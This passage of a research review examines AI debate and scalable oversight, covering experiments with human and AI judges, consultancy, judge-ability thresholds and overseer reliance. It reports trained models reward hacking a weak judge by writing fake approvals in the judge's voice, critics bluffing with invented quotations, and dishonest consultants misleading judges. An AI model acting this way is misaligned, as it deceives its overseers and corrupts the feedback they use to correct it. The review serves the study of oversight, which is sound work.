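Non-programmers appeared able to judge code, and debate appeared not to help them, but the report attributes these results to the models' limitations. Consultancy was meant to show that a dishonest expert can exploit a judge's ignorance, but these models were not persuasive enough to do so. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. On the harder programs, the model defending the right answer also made many mistakes.

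The judges' explanations show how they reached their verdicts. One program counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I". Given the text "Hello world", it should return 0, but a consultant had to argue for 1. When the judge pressed for a reason, the consultant appealed to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge concluded that the consultant had no evidence. Other judges caught a model contradicting itself, and one worked through the computation by hand.

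Such methods can fail when the error is subtler. Both wrong verdicts in the first trial's debates concerned a program that looks like a standard routine for writing a number in another base. The standard routine would turn 8 into 22 in base 3, but this program subtracts where the standard one divides, so it returns 222. To notice this, a judge has to trace the program's steps rather than rely on its apparent purpose.

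The search engine should have let judges check claims about the programming language, but they used it less than twice per session on average. In several cases they searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside that program. People who lack a skill may also not know what to look up.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Experiments that use stories or code avoid subjects on which judges already have views, but Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19 because people have strong views about it. From 650 Americans who completed a survey, they picked 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. One claim the judges assessed was that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued for and against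 each claim, citing reliable and unreliable sources, which the judges could not consult.

| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by the same amount. The difference between debate and consultancy was large for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it could have arisen by chance.

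The researchers measured calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so the judges' stated probabilities went from slightly less reliable than always saying 50 per cent to much less reliable.

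However, all 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's ten-point lead may therefore come from better judges or from practice. The chosen judges apparently knew little more about COVID-19, since their first answers were only two points more accurate than those in the consultancies, but they may still have been better at using what the debaters told them. Comparing the same 51 people's consultancies with their debates would help to separate the effects.

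When the consultant defended the wrong answer, sceptical judges ended up right in 47 per cent of sessions and mainstream judges in 29 per cent. When the consultant defended the right answer, the sceptics did slightly worse, at 82 against 86 per cent. People who distrust official advice on vaccines may also distrust an AI consultant, which helps when the consultant is wrong half the time. In debate, where an opponent challenges the AI's claims, the two groups did about equally well. Over all consultancies, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Each judge also contributed several sessions, so the figures are less certain than they would be if every session had a different judge.

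### Correcting mistaken beliefs about technology

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technological developments that few of them knew well, such as mirror life and nuclear fusion. People rarely have strong convictions about these subjects, as most do about COVID-19, so myside bias should have been weaker.

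Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements that matched the general ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy in a consultancy instead.

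The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, randomly dropping some of the larger group when necessary, so about half the judges started out with wrong beliefs.

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in consultancies, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. In total, 34 people changed their answers after a consultancy, compared with 23 after a debate.

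Most of the improvement came from people who started with the wrong general belief. Their accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, while that of the others rose from 62 to 70 per cent. Even after the debate, the first group's accuracy was below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

The overall accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than chance either, since the margin of error with 92 people is about ten percentage points. The 19 corrections against four new mistakes are much stronger evidence that debate helps. The final accuracy also depends on how many judges start out wrong. If 80 per cent of them had held the right general belief, and each group had responded as it did here, about 65 per cent would have reached the right verdict.

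Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50.6 per cent on their original question. The difference could be due to chance, but if it held up it would be valuable, because it would mean that judges had corrected their general belief and not just memorised an answer.

Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell. Debate raised confidence from 58 to 68, a smaller increase than the one in accuracy. Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. In the pooled data from the debate and group discussion experiments, 61 per cent of all verdicts were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28 per cent of verdicts reached that threshold, so a developer who relied on them would have to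 discard or recheck the rest. People who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more from debate than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups judge better than individuals. To test voting, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes, with or without extra weight for confident members. In separate experiments, people discussed the debate online, either with one another for three to ten minutes or with two AI models that argued for opposite answers.

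| Method | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Voting produced 19-point gains, compared with 16 points for single judges, but these gains are measured from a vote before the debate to a vote after it, so most of the improvement comes from the debate. Across the three experiments that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 59 per cent of the time after the debate. If three people are each right 59 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 63 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of correct groups from 45 to 47.

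Discussion among people raised their average confidence from 66 to 71, but slightly fewer of them were right afterward.

### AI models in the judge's seat

Debate helped AI judges less. Without special instructions, they usually had the right answer before the debate, so debate could lower their accuracy more than it could raise it. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

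The researchers created AI judges that started out wrong by instructing them to hold the wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13 to 8 per cent during debate, whereas the accuracy of people who held the wrong belief more than doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4 to 20 per cent. It is hard to tell how much this reveals about open-mindedness in AI models. The researchers told the models to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so a model that kept its wrong answer may have been playing its assigned role.

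Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges and got nearly the opposite result. When the debaters knew these details, the AI judges reached 78.5 per cent accuracy and the human judges 70.1 per cent. The AI models may have known more about COVID-19 than they showed when playing a sceptic, so their higher score does not necessarily mean they followed the arguments better.

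AI judges on panels in Carro's experiments tended to conform to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, the dissenting judge switched sides in 54 per cent of cases, while members of the majority switched in only 5 per cent. Reaching agreement reduced the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Even when the judges did not have to agree, lone dissenters who were right switched more often than those who were wrong. Discussion did raise the accuracy of panels of seven that mixed different models and assigned personalities, from 58 to 64 per cent. Otherwise, adding judges made no reliable difference.

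### How much judges differ

Michael and colleagues say their judges varied in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. Some of this is luck, because the average person judged only about eight of these debates, and someone with an 84 per cent chance of being right each time has a one-in-four chance of judging all eight correctly.

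The researchers also fitted a statistical model, mainly to check that debate's advantage did not come from changes in who was judging. The model estimates how widely judges' skill varies in each setting, using log-odds, the same ln(p / (1 − p)) that turns votes into scores for a reward model. For human debates, the average judge's log-odds of being right were 1.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. The first row of the table gives these results as percentages. About one judge in six would be worse than the "weaker" judge in the table, and about one in six would be better than the "stronger" one.

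| Setting | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| Consultancy with a person | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

The choice of judge mattered fairly little when two good human debaters argued, but a great deal when GPT-4 was the consultant. A consultancy judge has to find the flaws in the argument alone, and some people are much better at this than others. Judges learned, for example, to ask for a longer version of a quotation or to present the consultant with their own case for the opposite answer. The second row suggests that an opponent can make up for a weak judge only by arguing well, which GPT-4 often failed to do.

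These estimates come from 19 people and are very rough. The model used human debate as its baseline, so its estimates of the spread in the other settings could be equal or wider, but not narrower. Since most of the judges were competitive debaters who got feedback after every verdict, the spread among ordinary people is probably wider.

### The missing measurements

No debate experiment appears to have compared judges' accuracy with their scores on tests of intelligence, reflection or open-mindedness. Michael and colleagues recorded who judged each debate but did not test the judges. Rahman and colleagues recorded judges' education, politics, place of residence and experience with AI. Their statistical models of accuracy include all of these except education, which is the closest of the four to cognitive ability. Carro and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs and confidence, but their appendices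 contain no test of ability or thinking disposition.

The nearest evidence is an experiment, cited by Carro's team, in which Li Shi and colleagues used debates among several AI characters to try to reduce confirmation bias (also called myside bias). The debates did not shift people's beliefs more than ordinary search results did, but they gave some protection to people especially prone to the bias. This suggests that debate's effects depend on a person's disposition, although the study was not about reaching correct verdicts.

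Existing experiments would probably have missed a link with intelligence even if they had tested for it. Suppose judges' true accuracy in human debates varies with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, as Michael's model implies. Over eight debates, luck adds variation of about 13 points, so a judge's observed accuracy has a reliability of only 0.15. If the true correlation between intelligence and judging skill were 0.5, and the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.8, researchers should expect to observe

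0.5 × √(0.15 × 0.8) ≈ 0.17

A study would need about 260 judges for a good chance of detecting this, or about 1,800 if each person judged only one debate, as in Carro's experiments.

Comparing the experiments cannot show how judges' cognitive ability affects their accuracy. Michael's judges, most of them student debaters, were right 84 per cent of the time and Carro's members of the public 58 per cent, but the questions, the debaters and the judges' starting beliefs differed too. The samples also exclude many of the people who would be worst at the task. Carro's team recruited about 690 people and dropped more than a quarter of them, many because they failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

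### Lacking a fact and losing the thread

A judge can give the wrong verdict because a crucial fact never came up, or because it came up and the judge failed to see what followed from it. Intelligence should help mainly with the second kind of error. One way to tell the two apart is to supply the missing fact and see whether the judge then gives the right verdict. Parrish's judges did better when they were shown well-chosen extracts from the text, so at least some of their errors came from a lack of information.

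Michael and colleagues sorted their judges' mistakes by cause, and a mistake could have several. In 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Judges overlooked a clear argument for the right answer about as often in both formats, in about 6 per cent of all debates and 5 per cent of all consultancies. Such lapses accounted for 38 per cent of wrong verdicts after debates and 20 per cent after consultancies, mainly because judges made fewer mistakes in debates. Debate's advantage seems to have come from bringing out evidence.

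Most of the evidence for debate comes from judges who could understand the answer once they had the facts. For example, anyone who reads English can understand why an invoice in a spy story is incriminating. Carro and colleagues chose questions that were unfamiliar but simple in structure, and they caution that their results may not extend to problems that take many steps of reasoning. In his talk, Michael noted that Google DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on tasks without a hidden text, though the judges there were AI models.

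Only in the code debates did human judges have all the information they needed and lack only the ability to follow it. The program and its input were on the screen, so a programmer could have worked out the answer without a debate. The judges did well against models that lied badly. How they would do against a skilled liar is unknown, and differences in cognitive ability would be most likely to show in that case.

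## Whether debate needs a minimum level of judge ability

Debate could help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A judge who accepts correction may reach better verdicts than they could alone, but one who welcomes any evidence for their existing view, and ignores reasons to distrust that evidence, teaches the debaters to supply more of it.

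Irving and Askell called the threshold only an intuition. They thought the region between clear failure and clear success might be very large, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall below it. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on.

### How a small difference could become a large one

Ability varies gradually, so it may seem odd that debate should start to work at a particular level. Training could produce this effect. Suppose that an AI debater argues for the truth half of the time, and earns one point for a win and nothing for a loss. Under the idealised training formula that Shapira and colleagues applied to sycophancy, the odds that it argues for the truth after training are

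e^(β(2q − 1)) to 1

where q is the share of debates that the truthful side wins and β is the strength of training. If the judge sides with the truth 55 per cent of the time and β is 10, the debater ends up truthful 73 per cent of the time. If the judge sides with the truth only 45 per cent of the time, the figure is 27 per cent. When β is 40, the two figures are 98 and 2 per cent. Researchers would need about 400 debates per judge to tell these judges apart reliably, but they would produce opposite kinds of AI.

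In this simplified picture, the middle region is narrower when training is stronger. The share q may also fall during training as dishonest debaters improve, so a judge whose q starts above one half may not stay there. Irving and Askell warn that in an experiment with randomly picked debaters, honesty could win only because the liars have not practised.

To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to show the same debates to judges of different ability and compare each judge's accuracy with and without the debate. The hypothesis predicts that debate lowers the accuracy of weak judges and raises that of strong ones. If weak judges gained as much as strong ones, that would count against it. Comparing debate only with consultancy is not enough, because a dishonest consultant can lower a judge's accuracy so much that debate looks good by comparison, even if debate leaves the judge less accurate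 than no help would.

Researchers can vary the ability of AI judges by swapping one model for another. This is harder with human judges, because recruiting people across a wide range of ability is expensive and researchers can't temporarily change a person's ability.

### The first comparison of AI judges

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debated questions from nine datasets, and four AI models acted as judges. All of these models are weak by the standards of 2026. On some questions, only the debaters could see an article containing the answer. On others, such as questions about mathematics or logic, judges and debaters had the same information, so the judges were at a disadvantage only in skill or general knowledge.

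| Judge, from weakest to strongest | Effect of debate when the article was hidden | Effect of debate when nothing was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Less accurate than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | Slightly more accurate |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | More accurate | Less accurate than alone |

The weakest judge's results fit the threshold hypothesis, but those of the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, do not. When no information was hidden from it, Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse after reading a debate between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this result is little evidence about overseeing a more capable AI, since the debaters were no more capable than the judge. The debaters could argue persuasively for the wrong answer but could tell the judge little it didn't already know about the right one.

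How well debate works may therefore depend on both the judge's ability and how far the debaters' ability exceeds it. The evidence for the two middle judges is thin, since GPT-3.5's gain was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that all four judges were at a disadvantage, because developers train chatbots to answer questions rather than judge debates.

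### A formula for the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the gap between overseer and AI in Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the AI wins, and give each side a rating for that game:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. An overseer who is 200 points behind wins 24 per cent of the time, and one who is 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent.

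These ratings measure skill at one game, which Engels and colleagues model as depending on general ability in three stages. At first, the player is too weak for the game, and small gains in general ability don't improve skill. Past a certain level, skill rises steadily with general ability, then levels off once the player has nothing left to learn. AI models showed all three stages in a simple counting game. The lower threshold marks where judging skill begins to grow, but debate may begin to help at a different level of general ability.

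In one study, language models' skill at judging debates rose with their general ability on three of four question sets, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. This suggests that a judge's ability matters more than the debaters'. However, the study used only 20 questions from each set and measured general ability by votes on Chatbot Arena, which partly reflect voters' preference for answers that agree with them.

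Engels and colleagues also calculated how well oversight would work through a chain in which each AI supervises a slightly more capable one. When the most capable AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, they estimate a 51.7 per cent chance of success for debate, compared with 9 to 14 per cent for their three other oversight games. They acknowledge that debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random gets half of all debates right, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games.

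Weak judges may do better when two AIs try to resolve their disagreement than when they debate it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge what they agree on. The weakest judge did 6.3 per cent better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 per cent worse. The paper attributes this to strong judges being able to learn from watching the AIs attack each other's arguments, while weak judges find an agreed chain of steps easier to check. The result comes from only one pair of AIs, and their agreement doesn't protect the judge if both make the same mistake.

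### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how judges respond to criticism. In their version of debate, one AI answers a question and defends its answer, and a second copy of the same AI decides whether to agree and gives its reasons. A weaker AI then judges whether the answer is correct. The consultancy version has no critic. In both versions, the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer.

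The questions came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself.

| Task and judge | Questions the judge could solve alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Correct verdicts with independent checking, consultancy → debate |
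|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Programming, gpt-oss-20B | 59% | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Programming, Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |
| Logic, Claude Opus 4.5 | 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Logic, Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |

The judges that benefited from a critic still did their own checking. One programming task was to build a tree, a branching diagram, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected totals below a minimum, but it set that minimum too low. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples supplied with the problem, found that they worked and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least 5, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced what the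 program did with a total of 3 and rejected the program.

The judges that did not benefit tended to summarise what the critic had said. In one case, a critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when its input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of tests, and in the row for 0 it described a special rule that the program did not contain. It then dismissed the objection with high confidence. The judge had all the information it needed to check the objection with a few lines of arithmetic.

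The paper reports that a judge's raw ability did not predict whether debate helped. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers about the same experiments, says that debate helped once the judge was "above a capabilities threshold". Both interpretations fit the table. Among the three programming judges, only the one with the highest solving rate benefited, which suggests a threshold between 59 and 65 per cent. But both logic judges benefited despite solving far fewer of their puzzles, so no single solving rate separates the judges that benefited from those that did not. A threshold that varies with the kind of question would explain this, but five pairs of models are too few to establish one.

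Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed, so the experiment cannot show whether a better critic would have helped gpt-oss-20B, or whether more careful checking would have been enough.

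More checking does not always help, because the judge may do it badly. When Kenton and colleagues told judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that the weaker judges replaced the debaters' good reasoning with their own poor reasoning. Checking therefore helps only if the judge does it well enough to improve on simply trusting the debaters, and the more trustworthy the debaters are, the better the judge must be.

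On the pairs where debate helped, the share of incorrect answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, since removing the later exchanges hardly changed the verdicts. When the researchers simplified the first programming judge's instructions, its gain fell to 7.3 points, so roughly half of the original gain depended on the wording of the instructions.

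In these experiments, debate did not help the weaker judges, but it did not clearly mislead them either. Under the threshold hypothesis, debate would mislead them if the debaters had been trained to win. These debaters had not been, and critics could agree with answers they thought were correct.

### When the debaters train against the judge

Training is the most important setting for the hypothesis, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is one of the few studies of it. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better. A Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its solutions, so it could hack the reward by exploiting this judge. The team knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

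Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell while its reward kept rising. The model learned to write comments in the judge's voice approving its own work. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about nine in ten solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. That accuracy didn't fall after its peak matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

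The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. Debate with a single criticism now protected the judge much less. The critic learned to bluff by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the other AI had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the first AI reply to the criticism, which had not helped the stronger judge, brought the final accuracy close to what the stronger judge had reached without a reply.

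The rules of the debate mattered as much as the judge's ability. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. A judge could therefore be good enough under one set of rules but not another, so a minimum level of ability would have to be specified for each protocol as well as each kind of question.

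The team also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, as in preference labelling. The model learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

### The judge's ability or the gap?

If debate needs capable judges, the ability required could be absolute or relative to the AI they oversee. An absolute requirement would be better for human oversight, because people will fall further behind as AI improves. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two possibilities by training small models on school mathematics with several different judges. A single judge assessed each answer, without a debate.

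In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters assessed a model about a sixth of its size, and a judge with 7 billion parameters assessed a model about a fifth of its size. After about 26 training steps, the smaller judge accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The larger judge reached that point after about 90 steps. If only relative ability mattered, the smaller judge should have taken at least as long as the larger one.

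Larger judges from the same family also came to accept fewer of the wrong answers they had originally rejected. When the smallest model trained against judges from the Qwen family, the judge with 1.5 billion parameters came to accept 98 per cent of these answers, the 3-billion judge 82 per cent and the 7-billion judge 37 per cent. This looks more like a gradual decline than a threshold. Size alone was a poor guide across families, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from two other developers came to accept 67 and 85 per cent.

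Across all 12 combinations, the judge's initial skill at telling right answers from wrong ones correlated at −0.69 with how far it eventually gave way, while the gap between judge and model correlated at −0.30 with the same outcome. Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to show that the first relationship is really stronger. Only one judge was smaller than the model it assessed, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges far less able than the AI, as people will be.

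### Ability and bias in AI judges

More capable AI judges are also less biased. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight AI models choose between pairs of answers, then choose again with the order swapped. The smallest model changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time, and the more capable MiniMax models still did so 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Adding meaningless padding to an answer misled the smallest model 55 per cent of the time and the MiniMax models about 13 per cent of the time.

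Across the eight models, accuracy and sensitivity to order had a correlation of −0.96. Part of this is built into the measurements, because a judge that changes its verdict when the order changes must be wrong in one of the two orders. Even so, the result contrasts with findings in people, since more able people are no less prone to several biases. This may be partly because the models probably differed far more in ability than the students in most psychological experiments, as the smallest model was right only 46 per cent of the time.

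Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate each other. The smallest model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when it debated a much stronger one, which would be strong evidence against a threshold if debate caused the gain. Yang and colleagues do not attribute the gain to debate because of a flaw in how the software recorded votes. Whenever it could not read a judge's opening verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and it did not count how often this happened.

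### From AI judges to people

Some of these findings also apply to human judges. A critic who is no better than the judge at spotting errors gives a human judge little help, and a correct objection doesn't help anyone who doesn't check it. People also fail to check when they could. The non-programmers in the code debates, for example, seldom used their search engine. Training is likely to exploit a person's consistent errors just as it exploits a model's, although the errors will differ.

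Nobody can convert a model's level of ability, whether given as 7 billion parameters or a 65 per cent solving rate on contest problems, into a score on a human intelligence test. In AI models, the willingness to check and the ability to check well seem to improve together. Elasky and colleagues note that their least capable judges were less likely to check and more likely to make mistakes when they did. In people, the two do not always go together, so an intelligence test is probably a less accurate predictor of how well a person judges debates than general ability is of how well a model does.

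AI judges also differ from human judges in knowledge, since they often know the answer before the debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues suggest that their mixed results with leading AI models as judges may partly reflect the debaters' small advantage over them. In 2024, debate lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's accuracy as a judge, but it was as capable as the debaters. This result is no reason to expect debate to make highly intelligent people less accurate, because they would be judging AIs that know more than they do.

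AI judges are also trained on similar data to the AIs they assess, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have. A person is unlikely to be fooled by a solution that includes a fake approval written as if by the judge. But people get tired, have political and moral convictions, and cannot read a 3,000-word argument in a few seconds.

There is little direct evidence on whether people fall below a threshold. Most judges in Michael's experiment started out guessing, and even the weaker ones did better than that after a debate. But the judges were mostly student debaters, and no AI had trained against them.

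Elasky and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on them, to see whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Researchers could adapt this test for people by showing them some programs with a genuine objection and others with an invented one. People who trust every critic would accept both kinds of objection and people who ignore critics would reject both, so only those who check could tell them apart. If the same people also took tests of intelligence and open-mindedness, researchers could see which better predicts checking.

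## Subject knowledge and knowing when to trust the AI

Overseers often see only one AI's answer, with no critic to point out mistakes. They know that the AI is usually right and have to decide whether to accept the answer. Someone who knows the subject may spot a wrong answer directly, but everyone else has to judge when to trust the AI. In two recent experiments on unfamiliar subjects, people did no better than they would have by agreeing with the AI every time.

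### What an overseer adds to a good AI

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure it, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting right advice. One cause of over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

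Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 75 right. An overseer then accepts or rejects each answer, and rejecting an answer means choosing the other option.

| Overseer | Right answers kept (of 75) | Wrong answers corrected (of 25) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rejects 8% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 69 | 10 | 79 |
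| Rejects only wrong answers, and all of them | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The overseer who scores 70 has some ability to tell right from wrong, since they are twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But there are three times as many right answers to spoil, so they do worse than someone who never looks. If the AI is right with probability a, the overseer improves on it only if

(share of wrong answers rejected) / (share of right answers rejected) > a / (1 − a)

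This ratio has to be above 3 for an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, and above 19 for one that is right 95 per cent of the time. Overseers therefore need to become more discerning as AI improves just to add anything.

If the verdicts are used for training, it also matters how much more often the overseer accepts right answers than wrong ones. An overseer who accepts everything rewards both equally, so the AI learns nothing from the verdicts. The overseer who scores 70 rewards 80 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, which weakly pushes the AI towards right answers, at least until it finds a kind of wrong answer that this overseer always accepts.

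### An AI that is right three times in four

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people in almost exactly this situation. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an initial answer, discussed it with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot, and then answered again. The chatbot had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

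People were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71 per cent afterwards, but the chatbot alone was right 75 per cent of the time. When the chatbot's own answer was wrong, people ended up right in 72 of 192 cases, or 38 per cent. Their overall score implies that they rejected about 18 per cent of its right answers. They were therefore about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but needed to be three times as likely to match the chatbot's accuracy.

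Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had overcome a wrong answer from the chatbot. In 20 of them, the chatbot had switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that is wrong but consistent.

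Before the conversation, half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did clearly better on questions the chatbot had got wrong, which suggests that seeing a case for the other answer makes people defer less to the chatbot.

Seven minutes on a question may be too little, so the second study gave people much more time. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions on similar subjects. The freelancers read an answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look into, also written by GPT-4. For example, one question asked which of two Lojban sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry".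 According to GPT-4's answer, one sentence used the word for crying and the other the word for screaming, and the list included looking up both words.

The freelancers were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it. They would have done just as well by accepting every answer, although together they must have spent around 1,700 hours on research.

Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias.

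However, some increase in confidence is reasonable. Suppose that a search exposes 40 per cent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If it finds nothing, confidence in the AI should rise from 75 to 83 per cent. If it exposes only 10 per cent of wrong answers, confidence should rise to 77 per cent. People should therefore be more reassured by a fruitless search if the search was good, but those who don't know the subject can't easily tell whether it was. Experts who looked at the research lists for the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong thought that only 39 per cent of the suggested points would help a non-expert find the mistake.

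### Knowing some of the answers

Earlier results had looked more promising. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people working with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either did alone. They suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts for the conference version of *Confirmation Bias* and found a different pattern in the questions that tested factual knowledge. People who answered correctly sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered wrongly sent 5.6. People who sent none did best. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

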